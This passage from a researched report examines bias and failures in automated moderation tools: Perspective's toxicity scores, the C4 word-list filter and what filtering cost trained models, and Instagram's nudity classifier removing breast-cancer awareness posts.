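Borkan and colleagues also collected 1.8 million real comments and had people label all of them for toxicity and 450,000 of them for the identities they mentioned. The identity labels covered phrases like "same-sex marriage", which a search for listed words would miss. Tests on real comments found more bias than tests on the templates. The sixth model did better than the first on comments of under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added most of its harmless text, but the difference was much smaller across comments of all lengths. Results did not improve for even short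 comments about black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless examples.

The repair helped where the researchers had thought to add examples but did little elsewhere. A list of terms therefore limits a repair as much as it limits a blocklist.

### African American English

Adding harmless examples works if people can tell which examples are harmless. It was unclear whether they could do so for African American English, a dialect that many black Americans speak. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) reported that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although speakers of the dialect regard the second sentence as an inoffensive way to say the same thing.

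The researchers could not inspect Perspective's training data, so they studied how such a bias arises in two public collections of tweets labelled by crowdworkers. A program estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. In both collections, tweets that looked like African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive".

The researchers then trained a classifier on each collection. The first wrongly marked 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white users. The second wrongly marked tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports the same tendency in classifiers trained on five sets of tweets.

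The first classifier was nevertheless more accurate on African American English than on the other dialect (94.3% against 87.5%), so comparing accuracy by group would have suggested that African American English was at an advantage. Crowdworkers had presumably labelled so many tweets in that dialect as offensive that a classifier could match most of their labels by predicting "offensive".

These rates come from the researchers' own classifiers and don't directly measure how often Perspective made the mistake. When Sap and colleagues scored the same tweets with Perspective in December 2018, toxicity scores rose with the probability that a tweet was in African American English, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections. In random samples of tweets from two other collections, the correlations were only about 0.05. The labelled collections contained a lot of offensive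 language, which random tweets mostly lack, so the bias in everyday use was probably much milder than the sentence about "his ass" suggests.

The researchers asked crowdworkers about 1,351 tweets to see whether the labels could be improved. One group saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third saw the author's likely race. People who saw only the text judged that the tweet could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers about tweets in African American English. The share was 33.1% among people who saw the dialect and 30.1% among those who saw the race.

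Besides giving a fact about the author, the extra instructions stated that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them. They were effectively new reviewer guidelines with an exception, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the exception from the effect of knowing the dialect. Some annotators may also have wanted to avoid looking prejudiced. Under any of these explanations, the labels depended on what the annotators were told, and a classifier trained on them would reproduce the difference.

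Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders could measure Perspective's bias against the dialect but could not tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of text, each of which would need a different fix. In 2024, Resende, Nery and colleagues tested several tools, including Perspective, and still found bias in most of them (*A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods*).

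### Drag queens and coded hatred

A comment's meaning can also depend on the relationship between speaker and listener. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, ran Perspective on tweets from prominent American drag queens and found that a significant number of their accounts scored more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often insult each other affectionately. Linguists call this "mock impoliteness" and describe it as a way for LGBTQ people to cope with hostility.

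This seemingly absurd comparison follows partly from what Jigsaw chose to measure. Toxicity is different from hatred, and a white nationalist can write politely. A drag queen who greets a friend with an insult is worse if judged only on rudeness. Jigsaw's definition also asked whether a comment was likely to make someone leave the conversation, which would have separated the two cases because the friend is unlikely to leave. But annotators could label a comment toxic without considering that criterion, and the tool received only the text, with no information about who was friends with whom.

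*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) compared Perspective's scores for attacks on identity with the judgements of people from the communities concerned. Some of the largest disagreements involved posts that repeated a slur several times, but the annotators could see that the author was quoting abuse or using the word in a reclaimed sense. Another involved a homophobic slur that is also British slang for a cigarette.

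The same reliance on vocabulary made Perspective miss hateful comments that didn't use familiar words. Hartmann and colleagues report that it systematically missed hate speech that readers need background knowledge to understand. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, attacks on identity made up 39% of the comments that people found toxic but Perspective scored low. Others were threats, including one written as practical advice.

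*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) put three kinds of term into HateCheck's template sentences: coded terms that only some readers recognise as hateful, open slurs, and the ordinary names of groups. On average, Perspective gave sentences with slurs lower toxicity scores than sentences with the ordinary names, especially when the slurs were antisemitic. Its training data included thousands of hostile comments containing the common names, but it may not have recognised the rarer slurs at all. Gaps like this were even wider between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

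Changing the threshold can't fix both problems. Lowering it catches more coded hatred but also flags more harmless comments about gay people, and raising it does the reverse.

### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw kept working on these faults, and by 2020 *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* described Perspective as greatly improved. But every improvement changed the scores. Jigsaw announced only some updates, in an online group, and warned that it could not notify users of them all. Users also could not keep using an earlier version.

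Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's scores had changed on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Researchers give a language model the first half of each sentence, called the prompt, and check whether the model continues it with something abusive. The collection's creators had scored it all with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored it in February 2023, the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676.

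Many of the score changes look like corrections. The score for the opening of a sentence about "Semen Padang Football Club", an Indonesian team, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. The score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Some obscene compound words rose from low scores to high ones.

Even so, a website that depended on the old scores could have been badly surprised. The creators of RealToxicityPrompts had chosen 25,000 full sentences that scored 0.75 or more. By 2023 only 5,228 in the whole collection did. A site that removed everything above 0.75 would have gone from removing a quarter of these texts to removing a twentieth, without anyone there changing the policy or the threshold. (The collection contains far more high-scoring text than the web does, so the change on a real site would have been different.)

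Retraining Perspective also distorted comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark that then covered 37 models, had each model complete 1,000 of the prompts and used Perspective to find what fraction of the results were toxic. It scored each model only when the model joined, so models that joined in different months were scored by different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the old outputs in April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months. Thirteen models' results changed, and 24 models changed places. Of OpenAI's models, text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd on the same outputs, while text-davinci-002 kept the same score but dropped three places because other models' scores had improved.

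Pozzobon and colleagues recommend a simple fix. Benchmark maintainers can keep a fixed set of texts, score them whenever they add a model, and rescore everything if the results for the fixed set have changed. The same precaution would work for a website that uses a score threshold, and it doesn't depend on the provider announcing changes.

### One tool as filter and grader

Perspective began as a tool for comment sections, but AI developers also adopted it. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it and sorted 223 of them by purpose. Researchers used Perspective to filter language models' training text in 29 of these papers and to evaluate the models' output in 61.

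Using Perspective both to filter a model's pretraining data and to score its output hides Perspective's mistakes. Suppose the filter removes many harmless posts in African American English along with real abuse. The model sees less of the dialect and will probably write less of it. Its output then contains few of the words that Perspective wrongly associates with toxicity, so it gets a good score, and the damage done by the filter looks like an improvement in safety. Researchers have measured this damage in trained models.

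Developers also trained systems on Perspective's scores and then used Perspective to evaluate the results. Such a system scores highest when it reproduces Perspective's errors along with its correct scores, and is marked down for disagreeing with Perspective even when the system is right.

Hartmann and colleagues base this argument on published accounts of how developers built and tested their models. They did not measure how much the circularity distorted any particular result. Their reasoning is still hard to dispute, and it applies whenever developers check a filter with the same classifier that did the filtering. Avoiding the circularity requires a second source of judgement, such as people who label a sample of the text without seeing the classifier's scores.

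### What Jigsaw made public

Perspective's faults are well documented because Jigsaw helped people find them. Jigsaw published the finding about "I am a gay man", released the data and code from its experiments, and ran a public competition to reduce the bias. It also issued documentation for its models and advice on thresholds. Hartmann and colleagues criticize the tool severely, but they call this openness rare among commercial providers and warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than its closed competitors, which outsiders cannot inspect. Perspective did poorly in tests on real-world hate speech, but academic classifiers did worse.

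Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. Jigsaw's stated reasons are that AI has advanced and that there is less demand for a separate tool, and the notice offers no help with moving to another one. Some newer moderation models apply a policy supplied by the user, which at least makes the definition visible. OpenAI's moderation service, however, offers its current model under a single name, and OpenAI can change the model behind that name, so users face the same problem with retraining.

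After Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check an old result by scoring the text again. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text as a partial record and have asked Jigsaw to release the models and the annotators' guidelines.

Jigsaw's labels will stay in use through other classifiers. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. One of the filters for Dolma, a public collection of pretraining data, was also trained on comments that Jigsaw had released. *SLAyiNG* (2025) tested that filter and another classifier on queer slang, and found that they could rate drag expressions such as "throw shade" as being as toxic as reclaimed slurs.

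## The word list behind the C4 corpus, and what models lost

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a large collection of English web pages that Google researchers assembled to train a language model called T5. Developers have since used it to train many other models. The researchers started with the April 2019 copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and cleaned it with mechanical rules. They dropped lines that had fewer than three words or didn't end in a punctuation mark, and pages with fewer than five sentences. They kept only pages that a language-detection program rated at least 99% likely to be in English. They also dropped any page containing a word on a public list, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words".

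The list's makers wanted to keep rude words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. A list for that purpose can be broad, because a person who wants to search for "sex" can still type the whole word. C4's filter deletes any page that contains the word, whatever else is on it.

T5's developers said the rule was meant to remove "offensive language". That phrase doesn't define what is offensive or make any exceptions, so in practice the list was the policy. They released the programs for building C4 but not the corpus itself, and running the programs costs thousands of dollars. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues built and published the corpus, along with a second version made without the word list. Comparing the two versions shows which pages the list removed.

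### What was on the removed pages

Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort a random 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. They report that only 31% of the pages fell into the 16 groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, religion, law, politics, video games and baby care.

The other 69% weren't necessarily mistakes, because some groups consisted of hate speech, which the rule was supposed to catch, and a page about video games can be obscene. A group that is mostly pornography may also contain some sex education. To measure the list's precision, people would have had to judge a sample of pages against a definition of offensive language, which C4 didn't have.

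The researchers did read a few pages about sexual orientation. They had first searched for 22 kinds of identity word and measured how strongly each went with removal, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [ P(word and removal) / (P(word) × P(removal)) ]

The fraction compares how often pages contain the word and are removed to how often that would happen by chance. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", scored highest, above words for race and ethnicity. The researchers judged 22% of a random sample of removed pages mentioning "lesbian", and 36% of a random sample mentioning "gay", to be inoffensive or non-sexual. Several of these pages were about same-sex marriage or dating.

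The samples were small. The percentages suggest 50 pages for each word, of which 11 would be harmless for "lesbian" and 18 for "gay". The true harmless shares could plausibly range from 13% to 35% for "lesbian" and from 24% to 50% for "gay". Most of the removed pages with these words were therefore the kind the rule was meant to remove. But the harmless pages were also useful, because they would have shown a model how people ordinarily use the words. A shortage of harmless examples led early versions of Perspective to treat "gay" as an insult.

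The list even affected how T5 splits up words. A language model breaks text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and T5's developers built its 32,000-piece vocabulary from text that had already been filtered. As a result, "sex" isn't in the vocabulary, and Dodge and colleagues note that T5 splits it into "s" and "ex".

### Whose English the list removed

Dodge and colleagues also wanted to know whose writing was missing. They considered it infeasible and ethically questionable to guess who had written each page, so they estimated its dialect. They used a statistical model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets, along with the tweets' locations and US census figures on race and ethnicity. The model gives each page a probability for each of four varieties of English, and they assigned the page to the most likely one.

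| Variety of English | Share of its pages that the list removed |
|---|---:|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

In the finished C4, 97.8% of pages counted as White-aligned English and 0.07% as African American English.

The gap is huge, but the dialect labels behind it are poor. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same model on C4 and had three native speakers of African American Language, their broader term for the dialect, check a sample of the results. The speakers found features of the dialect in only 44.7% of texts that the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23% of those it gave its highest probabilities, 0.9 or above. The model seems to have been reacting to features such as abbreviations and the names of rappers like Lil Wayne.

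The classifier assigns a page to African American English if that dialect scores higher than each of the other three varieties, even if its probability is low. By Deas and colleagues' figures, only about 60,000 of the 280,604 pages in C4 assigned to the dialect had a probability of at least 0.5.

The 42% figure may also be circular. The list contains a slur that many black speakers use among themselves. If the dialect model associates that word with the dialect, the same word can both put a page in the African American group and get it removed. The 42% would then overstate the risk of removal for a page written in the dialect without such words.

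I would still expect the direction of the result to hold, because Deas and colleagues found supporting evidence in grammar.

A separate program looked for 17 grammatical features, such as "he running" for "he is running", which don't depend on rude vocabulary. Among the pages the dialect model had picked out, every feature was rarer in C4 than in the version made without the list. The list therefore seems to have removed a larger share of the pages in genuine dialect than of those the model had mislabelled.

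The pages that survived are a poor sample of how people speak. About 12% of them shared a run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) with hip hop lyrics. The three speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they recognised the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts, including one containing the line "Ball out by clicking the link below".

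The list partly achieved its purpose. The speakers considered 28.9% of the texts from C4 inappropriate for a language model to produce, compared with 48.1% of those from the version without the list, although they agreed very little with each other on this question. The list missed some offensive texts because they contained misspellings such as "fuk" or had asterisks in place of letters.

### Why long pages fared worst

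A rule that removes a page for a single word is more likely to remove long pages than short ones. We can calculate the size of this effect from the page and token counts that Dodge and colleagues published.

| | Pages | Tokens | Tokens per page |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Version without the list | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| C4 | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed by the list | 30 million | 42 billion | 1,400 |

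The bottom row shows the difference between the two versions. Removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept, so the list removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text.

Simple probability explains much of this. Suppose that each word on a page has the same small chance p of being on the list, independently of the others. A page of n words survives only if every one of them is clean, so

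probability of removal = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p, the chance that any given word is on the list, is 1 in 10,000, a page of 430 words has a 4% chance of removal and a page of 1,400 words has a 13% chance. The chance rises to 63% for a report of 10,000 words and nearly 100% for a book of 100,000 words, even though the expected rate of listed words is the same in all four.

This effect alone could produce most of the gap in C4. When p is very small, a page's chance of removal is roughly proportional to its length. If a corpus had nine pages of 300 words for every page of 2,300 words, its pages would average 500 words, but the removed pages would average about 1,200, even if offensive words were spread evenly through the corpus.

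A pornographic page may contain dozens of listed words, while a page about tax law will usually contain none. Some of the gap may also be real. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found that C4 pages with high toxicity scores from Perspective were about 2.5 times as long as usual. In the Pile, another training corpus, the figure was 3.5. They suggest that books may be part of the reason, since books are long and well edited but often contain strong language and erotic scenes.

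The rule is least reliable on long documents, because one word is weak evidence about the rest. A novel, a court judgment or a medical textbook will probably use a listed word somewhere. Counting listed words per thousand or deleting only the offending sentence would avoid this problem.

### What filtering did to the models

Longpre and colleagues also tested how the list affects a model. They trained 28 language models, each with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on different selections of text. For one model they filtered C4 with the word list, and for others they removed pages that scored above a chosen threshold on Perspective. This table shows changes relative to a model trained on C4 without either filter.

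| Pages removed from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output | Ability to recognise toxicity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Perspective score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Perspective score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Perspective score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Perspective score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Any word on the list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Lowest Perspective scores | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

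Filtering with the list made the model write less toxic text. But Perspective with a threshold of 0.7 did almost as well while removing 14% of the text, compared with the list's 21%. On the Pile, a threshold of 0.5 roughly matched the list while removing 19% of the text, compared with 29%. In both cases, the list removed about 50% more text than Perspective for a similar result.

That comparison is biased towards Perspective, because Longpre and colleagues also used Perspective to score the models' output. The word list might have done better if people had judged the output.

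The last column doesn't have this problem, since it comes from separate collections of hateful and offensive text. The researchers trained every model further on labelled examples before testing it, but the filtered models still scored slightly lower. The losses are mostly small, and the researchers trained each model only once, so a difference of a few tenths of a percent could be chance. Still, the scores fell steadily as the threshold became stricter, on both C4 and the Pile.

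The model that recognised toxicity best was the one trained without the *least* toxic pages. Toxicity filters are therefore a problem for anyone who wants to build moderation tools from language models, because they remove the text that such tools have to understand. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers should prioritise recognition and curb toxic output after pretraining.

Filtering also affected subjects unrelated to abuse. A Perspective threshold of 0.5 lowered question-answering scores by 2.0% on average, and by 3.3% on biomedical tests. The researchers note that having less text may explain the drop. However, another filter, which removed the 9% of C4 least like Wikipedia and books, raised the average score by 2.5%, so the choice of text matters as well as the amount.

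*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory (2021), examined which groups filtering harmed. The researchers started from C4 with the word list already applied and removed pages with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These thresholds are extremely strict. Only 0.6% of C4's pages scored 0.5 or more, but the strictest filter removed 78% of all pages.

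The researchers measured each model's loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse at predicting the next token. The strictest filter raised loss by 7% on the least toxic pages and by 34% on the most toxic. Overall, a 1.4-billion-parameter model with this filter performed about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size.

Filtering worsened the model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Loss was already higher on tweets in African American English than on tweets in White-aligned English, and filtering widened the gap.

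Welbl and colleagues also found a drop in the language model's ability to recognise toxicity. They trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the strictest filter.

Human raters confirmed that the filtered models were less toxic. But after the strongest measures, most of the outputs that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic were false positives. Of the most heavily filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Filtering further to lower the score would mostly teach the model to avoid that word.

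The same pattern appears when developers try to correct a finished model instead of changing its pretraining data. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested four ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. One trained the model further on harmless comments, two steered its choice of words as it generated text, and the fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on comments that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels.

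The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. One steering method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. To compare dialects, the researchers used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in White-aligned English and one in African American English. The original GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American English version, and that ratio rose to almost 400 as they increased the strength of another steering method.

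Crowdworkers who compared the models' writing also found that the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African American English.

These experiments tested steering, so their results are weak evidence of how much damage a filter on training data would do. Xu and colleagues attribute the problem to the labelled comments, which link identity words and African American English to toxicity. A filter built from the same labels would have the same fault at whatever stage a developer used it.

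### Newer corpora and other filters

C4 dates from 2019, and developers have since built much larger corpora with different filters. In the 12 that Deas and colleagues examined, the dialect model assigned at most 0.18% of pages to African American Language. The lowest share, 0.0009%, was in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text. Deas and colleagues contrast these figures with the roughly 10% of Americans who speak African American Language.

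That comparison makes the filters look worse than they are, because many people who speak the dialect write web pages in mainstream English. Even without the word list, only 0.11% of C4 would have been in the dialect, and the filters reduced that small share further.

Deas and colleagues then ran 16 automatic filters, including toxicity classifiers, language detectors and models that rate a page's quality, on pages from a lightly filtered corpus. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English. The test used pages to which the dialect model gave a probability of at least 0.8. In C4, native speakers had confirmed fewer than a third of the model's labels in that range, so the result may partly reflect how filters treat pages full of rappers' names and search terms.

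Switching filters can almost completely change what gets removed. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) sampled English pages from Common Crawl's August 2024 copy of the web and identified about 128,000 mentions of well-known people in each sample. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they were Western or "post-colonial", a group that includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. They applied seven filters and counted the mentions each removed.

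| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3% |
| Hatebase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, above 0.8 | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
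| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The first five filters look for harmful text. The last two keep pages that resemble a collection considered high quality, such as OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

The C4 list removed far more than any other filter for harmful text in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test, even though they used it to remove single sentences instead of whole pages. Its five most frequent matches were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". The test covered sentences that name people, so some of the matches for "dick" may well have been men called Dick. The Hatebase list concentrates on racism and misogyny, but one of its most frequent matches was the phrase "married to".

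The classifiers also disagreed with each other. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText did. Developers who pick one of these classifiers are also picking its definition of harm, probably without having compared the two.

Under all five filters, the group that lost the largest share of mentions was a group of women. The difference is negligible with Perspective but substantial with the C4 list. Part of the C4 difference comes from the list removing text it was meant to remove, since the occupation filtered out most often among Western women was pornographic actor. The researchers accept that removing such text isn't necessarily bad, but it does leave some groups with less coverage.

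The quality filters removed more mentions of men and were bad at removing harmful text. The Wikipedia-based filter kept about 90% of the sentences that other filters had flagged, and the OpenWebText-based filter kept 69% of them while discarding 45% of all sentences. Longpre and colleagues had already found something similar in trained models, where quality filtering made toxic output more common.

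### Why builders still use word lists

Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web text. They argue that whether a word is offensive depends on the speaker and the setting, and that people can be hateful or lewd without using any listed word. Evidence from trained models mostly supports them, since a classifier can reduce toxic output about as much as a word list can while removing less text.

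Builders have practical reasons to ignore this advice. A program can check a page against a list almost instantly on an ordinary computer, and Xu and colleagues describe training corpora as too large for anyone to filter in fine detail. At a tenth of a second per page, Perspective would have needed 15 months to score C4's 395 million candidate pages one at a time. Sending many pages at once would shorten that, and simple classifiers such as FastText, which run on the builder's own machines, are much quicker. Computing demands were a stronger reason to use word lists in 2019 than they are now.

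A ready-made list also saves the work of deciding what to forbid. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which describes the multilingual corpus OSCAR 22.01, reports using another borrowed list to find adult content. Schools use this list of about 3.7 million web addresses to control internet access, and its maintainer updates it two or three times a week. Websites are matched by address, so a medical page isn't flagged for containing the word "sex". However, the list includes some social networks where only part of the content is adult. A school might reasonably block these, but a corpus builder might want to keep them.

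The best argument for word lists is that outsiders can check them. Anyone can read the C4 list, run it again and get the same result. Dodge and colleagues could reconstruct what it had removed because T5's developers had named the list. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their results are harder to reproduce because Perspective's scores may change. In a survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers had not released their filtering programs, and that reports on ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, described no filter for harmful text.

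Dodge and colleagues remark, though, that the topics the C4 list excluded were hard to predict. Anyone could see that the list contained "sex", but it took an analysis of the removed pages to discover that some were about infant care. A builder who publishes a list should therefore also publish a sample of what it removes.

A word list does less harm when a match sends the page to a slower, more careful check. On C4, that check would have covered only 21% of the text. Some biology filters have since combined word lists and classifiers in this way. The second check can prevent the removal of harmless pages that contain a listed word, but hateful pages without a listed word never reach it.

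## Instagram's nudity classifier and the exception for breast cancer

Unlike the C4 word list, Instagram's ban on nudity has several written exceptions. One of them allows uncovered female nipples in posts that raise awareness of breast cancer, but in October 2020 the platform's software removed such a post.

The post came from a user in Brazil, where campaigners observe "Pink October", a month of publicity about breast cancer. It was a single pink image with a title in Portuguese and eight photographs of symptoms, with short descriptions such as "ripples" and "wounds". Five of the photographs showed nipples, and in the other three the nipples were out of shot or covered by a hand. The user added no caption, so the only explanation of the photographs was in the image itself.

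A classifier trained to find nudity in photos detected the post, and the software removed it without human review. The user appealed to Facebook (now Meta) without success. The company had said publicly that the pandemic had left it short of reviewers and that not every appeal would reach a person, so this one may have received no human review either. Meta restored the post in early December, after the Oversight Board took up the case and more than a month after the campaign had ended.

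In its January 2021 decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, the Oversight Board held that the exception plainly covered the post, and Meta agreed. Meta had asked the Board to drop the case because it had already restored the post, and had argued that it didn't matter whether software or a person had made the mistake. The Board thought this mattered a great deal, reasoning that when software does all the enforcing, the policy is effectively embedded in the code.

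The written rules were also inconsistent. Facebook's Community Standards, which applied on Instagram too, made an exception for breast cancer awareness, but Instagram's own Community Guidelines left it out. Their short version told users not to post nudity, and their long version mentioned only breastfeeding and mastectomy scars. The removal notice quoted the Guidelines, so the user learned about the ban but not the exception. Meta conceded in its response, *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, that the same notice on Facebook would have mentioned health contexts. The mismatch made it harder to write a good appeal, though it didn't cause the removal.

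### Why the classifier missed the exception

A picture falls under the nudity ban because of what it shows, but the exception for breast cancer depends on why somebody posted it. A photograph of a breast in a guide to symptoms may look much like one in a pornographic post. In this case, the evidence of the post's purpose was mostly in its words.

The Board concluded that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" at the top of the picture. Meta replied that its models already took account of text in images. It blamed the error on a lack of training examples, because posts about breast cancer were very rare compared with forbidden nudity. Meta also said that some people had started putting "breast cancer" or "cervix cancer" on forbidden pictures to get them past the software, so it could not train the classifier to ignore everything containing those words.

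These explanations are more similar than they seem, because a model can detect words and still give them almost no weight if they seldom changed the right answer in its training examples. Outsiders can't inspect the classifier to check whether this happened, but Meta's account resembles what happened with Perspective and the word "gay", where the training data also had too few harmless examples.

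Ordinary tests also miss this problem because posts about breast cancer are rare. Suppose 10,000 posts show uncovered nipples and 50 of them are about breast cancer. A classifier that removes all 10,000 is 99.5% accurate, even though it wrongly removes all 50 posts about breast cancer. Meta says it typically automates removals only when the software is at least as accurate as its reviewers. This classifier could easily meet that standard, and only a separate test on the exceptions would reveal its errors.

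Meta's concern about evasion is serious, because anyone can type "breast cancer" on a picture. The Brazilian post was convincing because its eight photographs and the descriptions of what each one showed fitted together. Software that allowed any image containing the words would be easy to fool. Sending those images to a human reviewer would help evaders much less, and Meta later built roughly this system.

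### What Meta changed

The Board's recommendations covered much more than the classifier. Meta accepted those about detection and wording fairly quickly, but was much slower with those that would have shown how often its software was wrong.

| Recommendation | Meta's answer in February 2021 | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Detect text on images better, so that awareness posts are not wrongly flagged | Accepted | In place since July 2021 |
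| Add breast cancer awareness to Instagram's guidelines | Accepted | Wording added |
| Explain in removal notices how the two sets of rules relate | Accepted | Still in progress in November 2021 |
| Let users appeal automated nudity removals to a person | Assessing feasibility | Declined |
| Tell users when software made the decision | Assessing feasibility | Still assessing in November 2021 |
| Publish the number of automated removals and how many reviewers reverse | Assessing feasibility | Still assessing in November 2021 |
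| Audit a representative sample of automated removals | No separate answer | Marked complete in 2021, but not addressed according to the Board |

The last row needs explaining because Meta (2021) combined the audit with the request for better detection in a quarterly update and marked the pair "complete", although it described only detection work and no audit. Meta had introduced keyword-based changes early that year, and in the third quarter it added a model that predicts whether a picture containing nudity also relates to health.

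Meta has published some evidence that the new detection works. According to Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer*, the new detection helped send 2,500 more pieces of content to human reviewers in about 30 days up to 27 March 2023, all of which the software would previously have removed. Meta told the Board the figure was 1,000 for the four weeks from 21 March to 18 April. The periods overlap by a week, and Meta doesn't explain the difference alongside either figure.

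Both numbers count posts that reached a reviewer. They don't show how many of those posts the reviewers allowed, so some may have been the disguised pornography that Meta had warned about. There is no count of the awareness posts that the software kept removing, so nobody can work out what share of the mistakes the repair prevented. Both periods also fall in spring, while most campaigning takes place in October.

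Even so, the fix was sensible because Meta changed how it handled the small group of posts the software was most likely to misclassify, rather than raising the threshold for all nudity.

### The mistakes that continued

In 2023 Meta removed an animated video on breast self-examination that a woman had posted to Facebook in April 2014. Fewer than 500 people had seen it in nine years. Meta restored the video once the Oversight Board asked, and the Board's *Breast Self-Exam* notes that it is unclear why the removal came so late. The woman remarked that nothing would have happened if the breasts had been male.

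The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) covers a later, larger group of cases, made up of fifteen posts from October and November 2024 by users in eleven countries. Six were drawings of symptoms that encouraged people to check themselves. Five showed mastectomy scars and tattooed nipples, with hashtags such as #mastectomy. The other four combined pictures with visible nipples and accounts of the disease by people who had had it. Meta had removed all fifteen, and acknowledged in its *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) that every removal was an error.

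Many of these posts stated their purpose in captions and hashtags, which are easier for software to read than words inside a picture, so failing to detect text in images can't fully explain the mistakes. The Board's decision does not establish whether software or people made the first mistakes, and sending more posts to reviewers helps only if the reviewers judge them correctly. The Board accepted that Meta had carried out its recommendation on detection, but thought the audit and the right to human review were now necessary too.

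Fifteen mistakes don't give an error rate, because the total number of awareness posts is unknown. The repair may well have prevented thousands of other mistakes, but the problem has not gone away. In its open letter *Add your name*, the British charity Breast Cancer Now reported that Meta had deleted some of its posts in October 2026 or hidden them behind a "sensitive content" screen. The charity did not object to the policy, which it agreed allows such posts, but asked Meta to enforce it sensibly.

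### One wrong entry in an image bank

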